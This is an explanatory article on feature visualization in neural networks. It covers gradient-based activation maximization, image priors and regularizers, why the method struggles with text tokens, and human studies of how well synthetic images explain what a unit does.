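# Why optimization-based feature visualization works for images but not for text

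## Maximizing an activation by changing the input

Feature visualization is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network detects. A researcher picks the part, builds an input that makes it respond as strongly as possible, and examines that input. For image networks, the method has produced pictures in which people recognize fur, curves or balls. For language models, which process and produce text, it has mostly produced unreadable strings of word fragments.

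*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another, but someone studying an artificial network can read every activation and calculate how each would change if the input changed.

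### Units, features and activations

A neural network transforms a list of input numbers layer by layer, using adjustable constants called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the final output is useful. Any single intermediate number can serve as a unit, and its value on a particular input is its activation.

The simplest target to maximize is the activation of a single neuron, which is one entry in the list of numbers a layer outputs. A weighted sum of many neurons' activations works just as well, and researchers call the list of weights a direction in activation space. In a language model, a layer outputs a separate list for each position in the text, so a researcher also has to choose the position at which to maximize the activation. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses the last position.

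A unit is a number, and a feature is a property of the input that someone takes the unit to detect, such as fur or the phrase "for example". Any claim that a unit detects a particular feature is a hypothesis, and sometimes a poor one. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic.

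Polysemantic neurons are common in language models too, which is why much recent work looks elsewhere for its units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output, h, as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's parameters, σ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is an SAE latent. Because only a few latents may be active at once, each tends to represent one feature. However, Cardoso and colleagues point out that the directions of different latents overlap, so one latent can interfere with another, especially at low activations. *ContextBench* (Graham and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of search in language models, describes latents as attractive targets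 because they are more precise than neurons.

### The maximization problem

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its mathematical form and the name activation maximization. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on the input x. The task is to find

x* = argmax f(x)

that is, the input at which f is largest. Training a network holds the examples fixed and varies the parameters. Activation maximization holds the parameters fixed and varies the input. Feature visualization, in the sense used here, is activation maximization done so that a person can read the resulting input; some work on text calls it "dreaming".

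The 2009 version also required the overall size of x to stay constant. A unit in the first layer adds up weighted pixels, so without this limit, multiplying every pixel by ten would raise its activation roughly tenfold, and the activation would have no maximum. Later versions often drop the requirement and control extreme pixel values in other ways.

To climb towards x*, researchers use the gradient. The gradient of f at x is a list with one entry for every number in the input, and each entry is the rate at which the activation rises as that number rises. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Gradient ascent then moves every input number a little in the direction that its entry indicates:

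x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

where η is a small step size, and repeats until the activation stops growing. The gradient describes f only in the immediate neighbourhood of x. For a small step it predicts the change in activation well; for a large jump it may predict nothing of use.

The search can also stop at a local optimum, an input that no single small change improves although better inputs exist elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues expected this to be a serious problem but found that it was not, at least in small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits or 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They started nine searches per unit from random pixels, and most arrived at roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They called the result surprising and acknowledged that they might have been consistently lucky.

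### Pixels and tokens

A typical input to an image network is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) uses this size to describe the procedure. Gradient ascent can slightly change each of the 150,528 values. Stored images are discrete too, since image files usually keep each value at one of 256 levels. But neighbouring levels look alike and normally have almost the same effect on the network, so a search can treat the values as continuous and round them at the end.

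Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a vector stored as a row in a table. The embedding goes into the first layer, and from there the calculation is as continuous as in an image network. But changing a token's number by even one selects a different token, which may have nothing in common with the original.

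Researchers can still compute a gradient for text by representing each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's entry and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same row as a lookup, but multiplication, unlike lookup, has a derivative. The resulting gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. However, a small step along this gradient turns a one-hot vector into a mixture of mostly one token with a trace of all the others, which doesn't correspond to any text. Researchers can feed the model such mixtures anyway (a sequence of freely chosen vectors in place of token embeddings is called a soft prompt). The search is then as smooth as with pixels, but the result is no longer text.

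If the input must consist of real tokens, it can only change in discrete jumps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ possible texts of 12 tokens. Because this number is finite, at least one text maximizes the activation, but nobody can try them all. Even the texts that differ from a given one in a single token number about 600,000, and comparing them reliably requires running the model separately on each.

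The usual explanation for why the method works for images but not for text is that images are continuous and text is discrete. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, write that dreaming had not worked on language models "because the input space is discrete". Cardoso and colleagues attribute the scarcity of such work mostly to discreteness, and Graham and colleagues also attribute the extra difficulty of language to it. This explanation needs testing because it plausibly accounts for why the search is hard, but much less obviously for everything else that goes wrong.

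### Measuring how natural a text is

To say that an optimized text is gibberish, and by how much, researchers need a measure, and language models themselves supply one. A language model takes the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a text of n tokens, its cross-entropy is the average surprise per token:

H = −(1/n) · [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

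where p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the n-th token after seeing the ones before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power H. A perplexity of 100 is a cross-entropy of about 4.6, and it means that the tokens were on average as improbable as a draw from 100 equally likely ones. When researchers speak of fluency, they usually mean low cross-entropy.

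What counts as a low perplexity depends on the length of the passage, because the model has to predict the first tokens from almost no context. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A perplexity of 121 (a cross-entropy of 4.8) would be very high for a long article, but it is only one standard deviation above the mean for passages this short. They treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably within the normal range, a generous threshold that allows perplexities up to about 400. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good prose, since a text that repeats one phrase over and over can score very well.

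### Four questions in place of one

The claim that feature visualization works for images but not for text combines four questions: whether the search can find an input with a high activation, whether anything keeps that input close to natural ones, whether a person can read it, and whether it represents what the unit usually responds to. Images and text can differ on each question separately, and success on one guarantees little about the others.

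Discreteness affects the search most directly. The nine searches of 2009 mostly agreed, but when Thompson and colleagues ran their token search 60 times on a single neuron of Pythia-12B, an open language model, the highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Many of the searches had clearly stopped at poor local optima. Comparing a small image network with one neuron in a 12-billion-parameter model is not a controlled test, but the difference is in the direction that the thesis predicts. To judge whether an activation is high, Cardoso and colleagues divide it by the highest activation that the same unit reaches on a large corpus of ordinary text. A ratio above 1 means that the search found an input that activates the unit more strongly than anything in that corpus.

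Even for images, a successful search over a continuous input can produce an unnatural result. When Olah and colleagues used only gradient ascent on the pixels, they got noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns, however carefully they tuned the step size. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that an unconstrained search produced for a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but no person would. Getting readable pictures required a prior, meaning anything that steers the search toward inputs that resemble natural ones. A regularizer is the term or procedure that imposes the prior, such as a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For text, the obvious candidate is a penalty on cross-entropy. Part of the gap between images and text may therefore come from the quality of the available priors, and that part would remain even with a perfect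 way to search over tokens.

The strictest prior allows only inputs that already exist. Researchers can run the network over a corpus and keep the passages or images with the highest activations. These top-activating dataset examples are the standard evidence in language research. *DORA* (2022), a paper on unusual representations in neural networks, divides the inputs that most excite a unit into natural ones, from a dataset, and artificial ones, from optimization. But strong priors can make it unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the prior, as Olah and colleagues note.

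Legibility also differs from naturalness, as two prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for Pythia-12B show. One neuron responds strongly to "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", which has a perplexity of about 85 and so counts as fluent, but a reader learns almost nothing about the neuron from it. Another neuron responds to "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example", which has a perplexity above 2,000. Its last words still give a good hint of what matters to the neuron, especially once the reader sees similar phrases in other prompts for the same neuron. Only people can judge whether a result is readable, so Cardoso and colleagues had three raters score optimized prompts from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). The 2009 paper could skip this step because it assumed that inputs can be displayed and mean something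 to humans, and it tested the method only on images.

Even a natural, readable input that strongly activates a unit may misrepresent what the unit does. Erhan and colleagues proposed the maximum as a good first-order picture of a unit's function, but it doesn't show how the unit responds to inputs that activate it less. For the neuron that responds to "for example", Thompson and colleagues found that phrases about examples made up almost all the prompts with activations above 5, while many other prompts also produced activations up to 5. A researcher who saw only the maximum would correctly describe what activates the neuron most strongly but miss the other prompts that excite it.

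Images have no clear advantage on this last question, and the ease of searching over them may even be a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. They note that searches from different random images often converge on similar results, so repeating the search may never reveal the second kind of face. Token searches that stop at many different local optima at least return varied prompts. Dataset examples can have the same problem as optimized images, because the nine images that activate a unit most may all show the same feature. Researchers call it an interpretability illusion when the evidence about a unit forms a consistent pattern that misdescribes what the unit responds to. Ordinary sentences from a corpus can produce this illusion as readily as optimized gibberish.

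## How gradient ascent produces a readable image

### Ascent without a prior

Gradient ascent on pixels repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step. Erhan and colleagues started with random pixel values between 0 and 1 and rescaled the image after every step to the average size of the images in the dataset. A single step size worked for all the units in a layer. They fed each finished pattern back into the network and found that it mostly excited the unit they had made it for.

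Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the loop to a much larger network, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and had learned from 1.2 million images of the ImageNet collection. They maximized

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S(x) is the network's score for one class, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how much large values cost. S(x) is the raw score, before the network's last step (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A search can raise the probability of "dumbbell" just by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes, and the images were indeed less clear when they maximized the probability. Olah and colleagues saw the same difference but suggest that the softmax may simply make the optimization harder.

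The target can also be a channel, which is the group of neurons that share a filter. A convolutional network slides each filter over the whole image, so a channel has a neuron for the same feature at every position. Olah and colleagues maximized whole channels for most of their pictures.

Without a penalty, gradient ascent mostly produces noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) reports that such images contain extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of common motifs without any overall structure. It describes even the images that Simonyan and colleagues got with their penalty as only slightly discernible. Olah and colleagues report that some of the unit's real feature appears after a long enough search, but the fine patterns still dominate, and a person can't tell from them what the unit detects in photographs.

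This noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small deliberate change, often too small to see, that makes a network misclassify them. A researcher can make one by starting from a photograph and following a gradient for a short distance. Yosinski and colleagues cite earlier work that explains both phenomena by the nearly linear behaviour of networks over short distances. For example, a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Shifting each value by one brightness level out of 256, up or down as the gradient indicates, would be too small a change to see, but each shift would raise the activation a little. If the network is close to linear, the shifts together would raise it as much as moving about 590 typical values across their entire range. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude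 Constrained Optimization* that networks trained to resist adversarial examples also produce these patterns less often.

It is less clear why the noise is high-frequency, meaning that it alternates from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues point to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, because a gradient passing back through such a layer picks up a checkerboard pattern, which the ascent then adds to the image. Yosinski and colleagues have a different hypothesis. In the first layer of the networks they measured, filters for coarse edges had an average activation of 90 and filters for fine edges only 5.4. For the next layer to use both, its connections to the fine filters probably need larger weights, and these larger weights also multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels. Ascent would then change fine detail more readily than coarse shapes. They call this explanation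 tentative, and Olah and colleagues also write that they don't fully understand the cause.

### Adding a prior to the update

Most of the remedies fit a formula that Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, derived for images of a chosen class y. They look for an image x that is probable as an image and that the classifier also assigns to y. By Bayes' rule, p(x | y) is proportional to p(x) · p(y | x). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each part of the sum contributes its own term to the update:

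x ← x + ε₁ · ∂ln p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂ln p(y | x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image toward more natural ones, the ε₂ term moves it toward the class, and the noise lets repeated runs produce different images. Unregularized ascent has ε₁ = 0 and no noise.

The 2013 penalty is equivalent to a very simple p(x) in which every pixel value independently follows a bell curve around zero. The logarithm of that density is −‖x‖² times a constant, and its gradient shrinks all pixel values by the same proportion at each step, which removes extreme values. This p(x) describes photographs poorly, because it makes television static exactly as probable as a photograph with the same sum of squares. Better remedies have to use some property that distinguishes photographs from static.

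### Penalties on fine detail

One such fact is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from noise and tried to produce an image for a classifier's "banana" output. The attempt didn't work well until they required the image to share statistics with natural ones, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. A common way to impose this is a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbours:

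TV(x) = Σ |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|

If a row of 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1 brightens steadily from black to white, the differences between neighboring pixels add up to 1, compared with 223 if the pixels alternate between black and white. The penalty therefore strongly discourages pixel-scale noise but has little effect on large shapes.

Yosinski and colleagues corrected the image directly. After each step they passed it through a function r that makes it slightly more regular:

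x ← r(x + η · ∂f/∂x)

Yosinski and colleagues tried four kinds of regularizer r. The first shrinks all the pixel values, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. The second blurs the image slightly at each application, which removes fine detail. The third sets the faintest pixels to zero, and the fourth does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation, so that the main object stands alone on an empty background. Each helped on its own, though several spoiled the image when they were too strong, and combinations helped more. To find good combinations, the researchers made images with 300 random settings, looked through them and kept four settings that complemented one another. They report that people can guess the class of an output unit from the resulting sets of images in nearly every case. This is encouraging, but they had chosen the settings by eye to make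 the images recognizable.

Penalties of this kind suppress real detail along with the noise. Blurring softens every edge. Total variation as written above penalizes a single sharp edge no more than a gradual change between the same two values, but it heavily penalizes textures such as fur. A bilateral filter reduces the problem somewhat by smoothing within regions while preserving the edges between them.

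Researchers still use these penalties. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes SAE latents of an image network by maximizing the activation minus both the squared-size penalty of 2013 and a total-variation term. *Hypersolid* (2026) uses total variation for a related task, reconstructing an image from the vector that a network computed for it. Its search starts on a canvas of 28 × 28 pixels and enlarges it in stages to 224 × 224, so coarse shapes form before there is room for fine detail.

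### DeepDream

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev and colleagues also started the ascent from an existing picture and maximized a whole layer at once. Olah and colleagues write this target as the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. Squaring has a useful effect on the gradient:

f(x) = Σ aₖ(x)²,  ∂f/∂x = Σ 2aₖ(x) · ∂aₖ/∂x

Each neuron's gradient is weighted by its current activation, so every step strengthens whatever the layer already faintly detects. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird turns into a detailed bird. The network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals, and the clouds filled with animals, including a cross between a pig and a snail. The results also depended on the starting picture. Horizons tended to fill with towers, while rocks and trees turned into buildings.

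Two weeks later they released the code in *DeepDream* (2015). According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), DeepDream grew into a small art movement. A DeepDream picture gives a rough idea of how abstract a layer's features are. It doesn't isolate a single unit, because it amplifies whatever the layer finds in that picture.

### Random shifts and rotations

Noise that excites a unit is often fragile, and a small change to the image can make the activation drop. Researchers exploit this by transforming the image at random before computing each gradient. In effect they maximize an average,

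maximize E[f(τ(x))]

where τ is a random transformation and E stands for the average over all the transformations that might occur. A stripe pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel. If it excites the unit in one position, it may well fail in the next, and over many random shifts the gradients that favour it largely cancel. A shape 50 pixels wide hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so the gradients that favour it add up.

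The procedure in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps. At each step it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. These transformations rely only on the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves or tilts a little, so they require no model of what images look like. Olah and colleagues found even small transformations very effective, especially when combined with a method for reducing high frequencies.

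### Searching in the Fourier basis

A penalty holds back fine detail even where the unit really responds to it. Olah and colleagues got around part of this problem by changing the numbers that the search adjusts. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of light and dark, from a single broad wave across the whole picture to alternations between adjacent pixels. In photographs, the broad waves are much the strongest. Instead of pixels, then, the search adjusts a list z with one entry per wave, and the image is

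x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and w contains a fixed weight for each wave, large for broad waves and small for fine ones.

Every image is still reachable, but the path to it changes. By the chain rule, and leaving out a constant factor, one step of plain gradient ascent on z changes the image by

η · F⁻¹(w² ⊙ F(∂f/∂x))

This is the ordinary pixel gradient with each of its waves multiplied by w². If w is inversely proportional to frequency, a wave with 100 cycles across the image changes 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle. Fine detail can still develop, but only if the gradient consistently favours it over many steps. Such a change of coordinates is called preconditioning. Olah and colleagues did something similar for colour. They measured how the red, green and blue values of pixels in the training images tend to rise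 and fall together, then optimized uncorrelated combinations of those values instead.

Preconditioning doesn't change which images have the highest activation, so it may not strictly be a prior. It does change which local optimum the search reaches, and it still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns with every other regularizer switched off. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it toward better optima, because ordinary ascent kept improving for as long as they ran it. In practice, the images looked much better and developed faster. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses preconditioning for the same reasons, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) applies it to a different target, an image that gives a classifier's last layer an input of zero.

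### Generators trained on photographs

A stronger prior comes from a second network that has learned to draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, which turns a code y, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. They searched for the code whose image excites the unit most:

y* = argmax [ f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

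The gradient runs from the unit back through the network under study to the pixels, and from there through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed. The search can reach only images that the generator can draw, and most of those look fairly realistic because the generator learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs. Keeping each number in the code within the range typical of real photographs also improved the pictures substantially.

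The results looked almost like photographs, more so than those of any earlier method. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. So even with a good prior, increasing the activation further doesn't make an image easier to recognize.

To test whether such pictures merely reflect the generator's biases, researchers trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. One classifier's altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. With the same generator, units for ordinary classes produced coherent, sharp, naturally coloured objects, while units for altered classes produced jumbled, miscoloured or blurred ones. Another experiment addressed the pictures for "school bus", which rarely showed a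 whole bus. Only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed the bus in a standard view. When the researchers gave the standard views their own class, the pictures for the new class showed entire buses, with wheels and windows.

These tests rule out the possibility that the generator imposes its own style regardless of the unit, but they don't settle where every detail comes from. If the background doesn't affect a unit's activation, the generator still has to draw one, and it will draw one that is common in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in the image for a "lawn mower" unit makes it more likely that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But the generator also learned from photographs, in which mowers presumably stand on grass. A weaker prior makes this kind of inference safer. When Mordvintsev and colleagues visualized "dumbbell", the picture included a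 weightlifter's arm. They had imposed only general image statistics, which contain no information about arms, so the association must have come from the classifier.

The generator had learned to invert the features of one classifier, CaffeNet, and it also worked less well on networks with different designs. Its pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues note that these networks' greater depth could be another cause, because it may weaken the gradient.

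In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the remaining hand-made part, the penalty on the code, with a learned prior. For this they used a denoiser, a network R that removes noise from its input. The difference between its output and its input points toward more probable inputs. For noise with a small variance σ²,

∂ln p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

which is exactly the quantity that the ε₁ term needs. A denoiser that worked directly on pixels was a poor model of photographs and explored them slowly. Working on the generator's code was faster, but the pictures hardly improved until they trained the generator itself to be part of the denoiser.

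*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies these ideas to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. The method optimizes the model's compressed representation of an image for one selected step, then decodes the result into pixels. The optimization starts from an image that the feature has already influenced and uses regularizers made for the compressed representation. This starting image presumably makes the result more legible, but it can also leave its own traces there.

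### Fixing the magnitudes for deeper networks

The 2017 recipe stopped working on larger networks. According to Fel and colleagues, deeper networks need more and stronger random transformations, and for modern designs no number of them is enough. The team generated pictures for all 1,000 output units of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and averaged the strength of each wave across the pictures. The pictures had far more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs, so slowing the fine waves had only delayed them. Pictures from older networks didn't have this excess.

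Their method, MACO, prevents fine waves from growing at all. Each wave in the Fourier transform has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its bright and dark bands lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of natural images and lets the search adjust only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}),  with r fixed

Objects remain recognizable under this restriction because people recognize them mainly by phase. The search adjusts half as many numbers, has no penalty weight to tune, and needs only random crops and a little added noise as transformations.

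Fel and colleagues compared the two methods on three modern networks. When they showed pictures made for one network, FlexiViT, to six other classifiers, the classifiers recognized the intended class in 64% to 96% of the MACO pictures and 25% to 61% of those from the older recipe. The improvement was much smaller on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance fell from 250 to 231 for FlexiViT and from 318 to 313 for a ResNet. It isn't surprising that both sets were still far from photographs, since natural magnitudes alone don't make an image look natural, and combining them with random phases produces a cloudy texture.

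Fel and colleagues also measured how the prior affects activation. When they removed the transparency mask (a display aid), the crops and the added noise from MACO in turn, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, while the distance from real photographs grew from 211 to 325. Most of the highest activations evidently come from images unlike real photographs. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a search confined to natural magnitudes may be unable to show a pattern that a network relies on but natural images lack. Others have still adopted the method. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses MACO to visualize the neurons that contributed to a classifier's decision.

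### Several images for one unit

A prior makes pictures readable, but they may still show only part of a class's variety. With the 2016 generator, nearly all the pictures for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, showed a close-up of a single plant against green, even from different random starts. They resembled the nine training photographs that activated the unit most, but the class as a whole was much more varied. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* produced more varied pictures by using noise and a learned prior.

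Without a generator, Olah and colleagues optimize several images at once and add a diversity term that rewards them for being different. They first need a measure of similarity that ignores where things are in the picture, or else the search could satisfy the term by moving the same object around. They borrowed one from artistic style transfer. For each image they compute a table G, the Gram matrix, from the activations aᵢ(p) of channel i at position p:

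Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) · aⱼ(p)

An entry is large when channels i and j are active in the same places, wherever those places are. The diversity term is then the negative sum, over all pairs of images m and n, of the cosine similarity between their tables:

C = −Σ (Gₘ · Gₙ) / (‖Gₘ‖ ‖Gₙ‖)

The search maximizes the activations and C together.

For one channel of GoogLeNet, the simple search produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all of them had a fur texture. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron responded to several types of ball.

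Because the term pushes the images to differ, it can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes. It also doesn't necessarily separate the types a person would, such as footballs and golf balls. An earlier method grouped the training images by their activations and made one picture per group, which divides the types more naturally but requires the dataset.

### A cheap and differentiable prior

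Images need a prior too, so discreteness can't be the only reason why optimized text is unreadable. The advantage of images is that their prior can be very simple. In almost any photograph, neighbouring pixels are similar, broad waves are stronger than fine ones, and objects survive a small shift. The noise from an unregularized search violates these regularities. Total variation takes only a few subtractions per pixel, random shifts take almost no computation, and the average magnitudes for MACO need computing only once. Gradients can also pass through all of them, so a single small step can raise the activation and keep the image natural. Generators need more computation and make the results harder to attribute, but researchers got recognizable pictures before they had them. The nearest equivalent for text, a penalty on cross-entropy, already requires running a trained language model, and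 its gradient leads back to tokens that can't change in small steps.

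## How well synthetic images explain what a unit does

A person may recognize fur in an optimized picture and still be wrong about what the unit detects, so recognizable pictures don't by themselves show that feature visualization works for images. Several teams have used a stricter test, measuring whether people who study such pictures can predict how a unit will respond to new photographs.

### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

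Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network rather than at its output. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one with a very strong activation for a channel of GoogLeNet and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the one with the strong activation, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. The participant also saw up to nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and up to nine with very low activations. These references were either synthetic images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017), or other ImageNet photographs.

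With synthetic references, the ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time. Without any references they were close to chance, so the synthetic images contain information about the units. But photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, raised the accuracy to 92%, and correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. People who knew feature visualization, or at least this kind of network, did no better than lay people. Photographs were also more helpful for channels that the researchers had picked because their synthetic images looked interpretable.

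Photographs have an advantage in this task because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is usually meant to help people understand how a network handles natural images. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but testing only with natural images limits what the task measures. Someone who mistakes a fur detector for a dog detector would still choose correctly in most trials, since the photographs with the most fur probably show dogs.

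Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another shortcut. They repeated the task on two other networks with photographs as references, but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because participants could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Elimination may therefore explain part of the margin over 50% in these experiments, by an amount that depends on the network.

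In one condition of the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw one strongly activating reference image and no weakly activating ones, so they couldn't use this shortcut. They were right 64% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. The 64% figure is probably the cleanest estimate of how much one synthetic image helps, at least for this network.

### More networks and harder choices

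Olah and colleagues had tuned their recipe for GoogLeNet, so results for other networks might well be worse. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task to compare nine networks. They chose 84 units at random from each and recruited crowd workers until 63 had passed the quality checks for each network and type of reference, collecting 76,000 usable responses.

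The researchers also adjusted the optimization separately for each unit, so that its synthetic images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Every search therefore succeeded by the usual standard. Photographs were still more helpful in every network where the researchers tested both, with accuracies of around 80%. They tested only photographs for the two vision transformers, because the existing procedure didn't produce coherent synthetic images.

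One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, as the lower noise of such networks would suggest. Photographs were still far more helpful, so noise can explain only part of their advantage over synthetic images.

The most worrying result came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder. They replaced photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range with slightly less extreme ones, with the strong image at about the 99th percentile of activation. In both networks they tried this on, accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic references and also dropped sharply with photographic ones. The units' activations had a single smooth distribution, so the researchers had no reason to suspect that the slightly weaker photographs excited the units for a different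 reason. Participants seem to have mostly learned to recognize a unit's very strongest inputs.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy with synthetic images. Confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for at most two networks, compared with almost all the networks when participants saw photographs.

In their own 2026 study, Colin and colleagues asked 377 participants to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected an SAE latent to be active, or to describe the latent in words, rather than make a forced choice. Each participant saw a synthetic MACO image, nine top-activating photographs and maps of the active regions together, so we can't tell from the results how much the synthetic image contributed. The results do show again that a feeling of understanding can be misleading. Of the six vision transformers, DINOv2 had the latents that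 people described most confidently, but its latents were also the hardest to locate.

### Whether optimization isolates the cause

Olah and colleagues had a good reason to prefer optimized images. In photographs, things that excite a unit appear together with things that don't. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so a person couldn't tell from them whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. Gradient ascent should add only what raises the activation, so its picture should contain feathers and little else. If that is right, synthetic images have an advantage that doesn't show up when people choose between two photographs, because the dog detector and the fur detector lead to the same choice.

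Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They started with a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covering part of the image. In one copy, the square was in the position that lowered the activation most, and in the other, it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's head, and not to the dog's body or the lawn, should be able to do this.

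Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. Without reference images, participants were right 60% of the time, since people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Synthetic images raised this to 67%. Ordinary photographs, photographs blurred outside the important region, and a mixture of synthetic images and photographs all gave between 66% and 67%. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible gave 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers.

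This is direct evidence against the claimed advantage, but the test was coarse. A 90-pixel square covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, so it could easily hide both an eye and most of the face around it. Accuracy was also close to chance for many units, whichever reference images were used. Synthetic images might therefore isolate causes for some units, or at a finer scale, without improving the average. Still, the experiment was a fair test of what synthetic images should do best, and they only matched photographs.

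The causal argument is correct that something in the optimized picture makes the unit respond. It is harder to tell which part does, because hand-designed regularizers may introduce their own biases, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns. The argument also depends on the unit responding to the same thing in photographs.

### Networks built to produce misleading pictures

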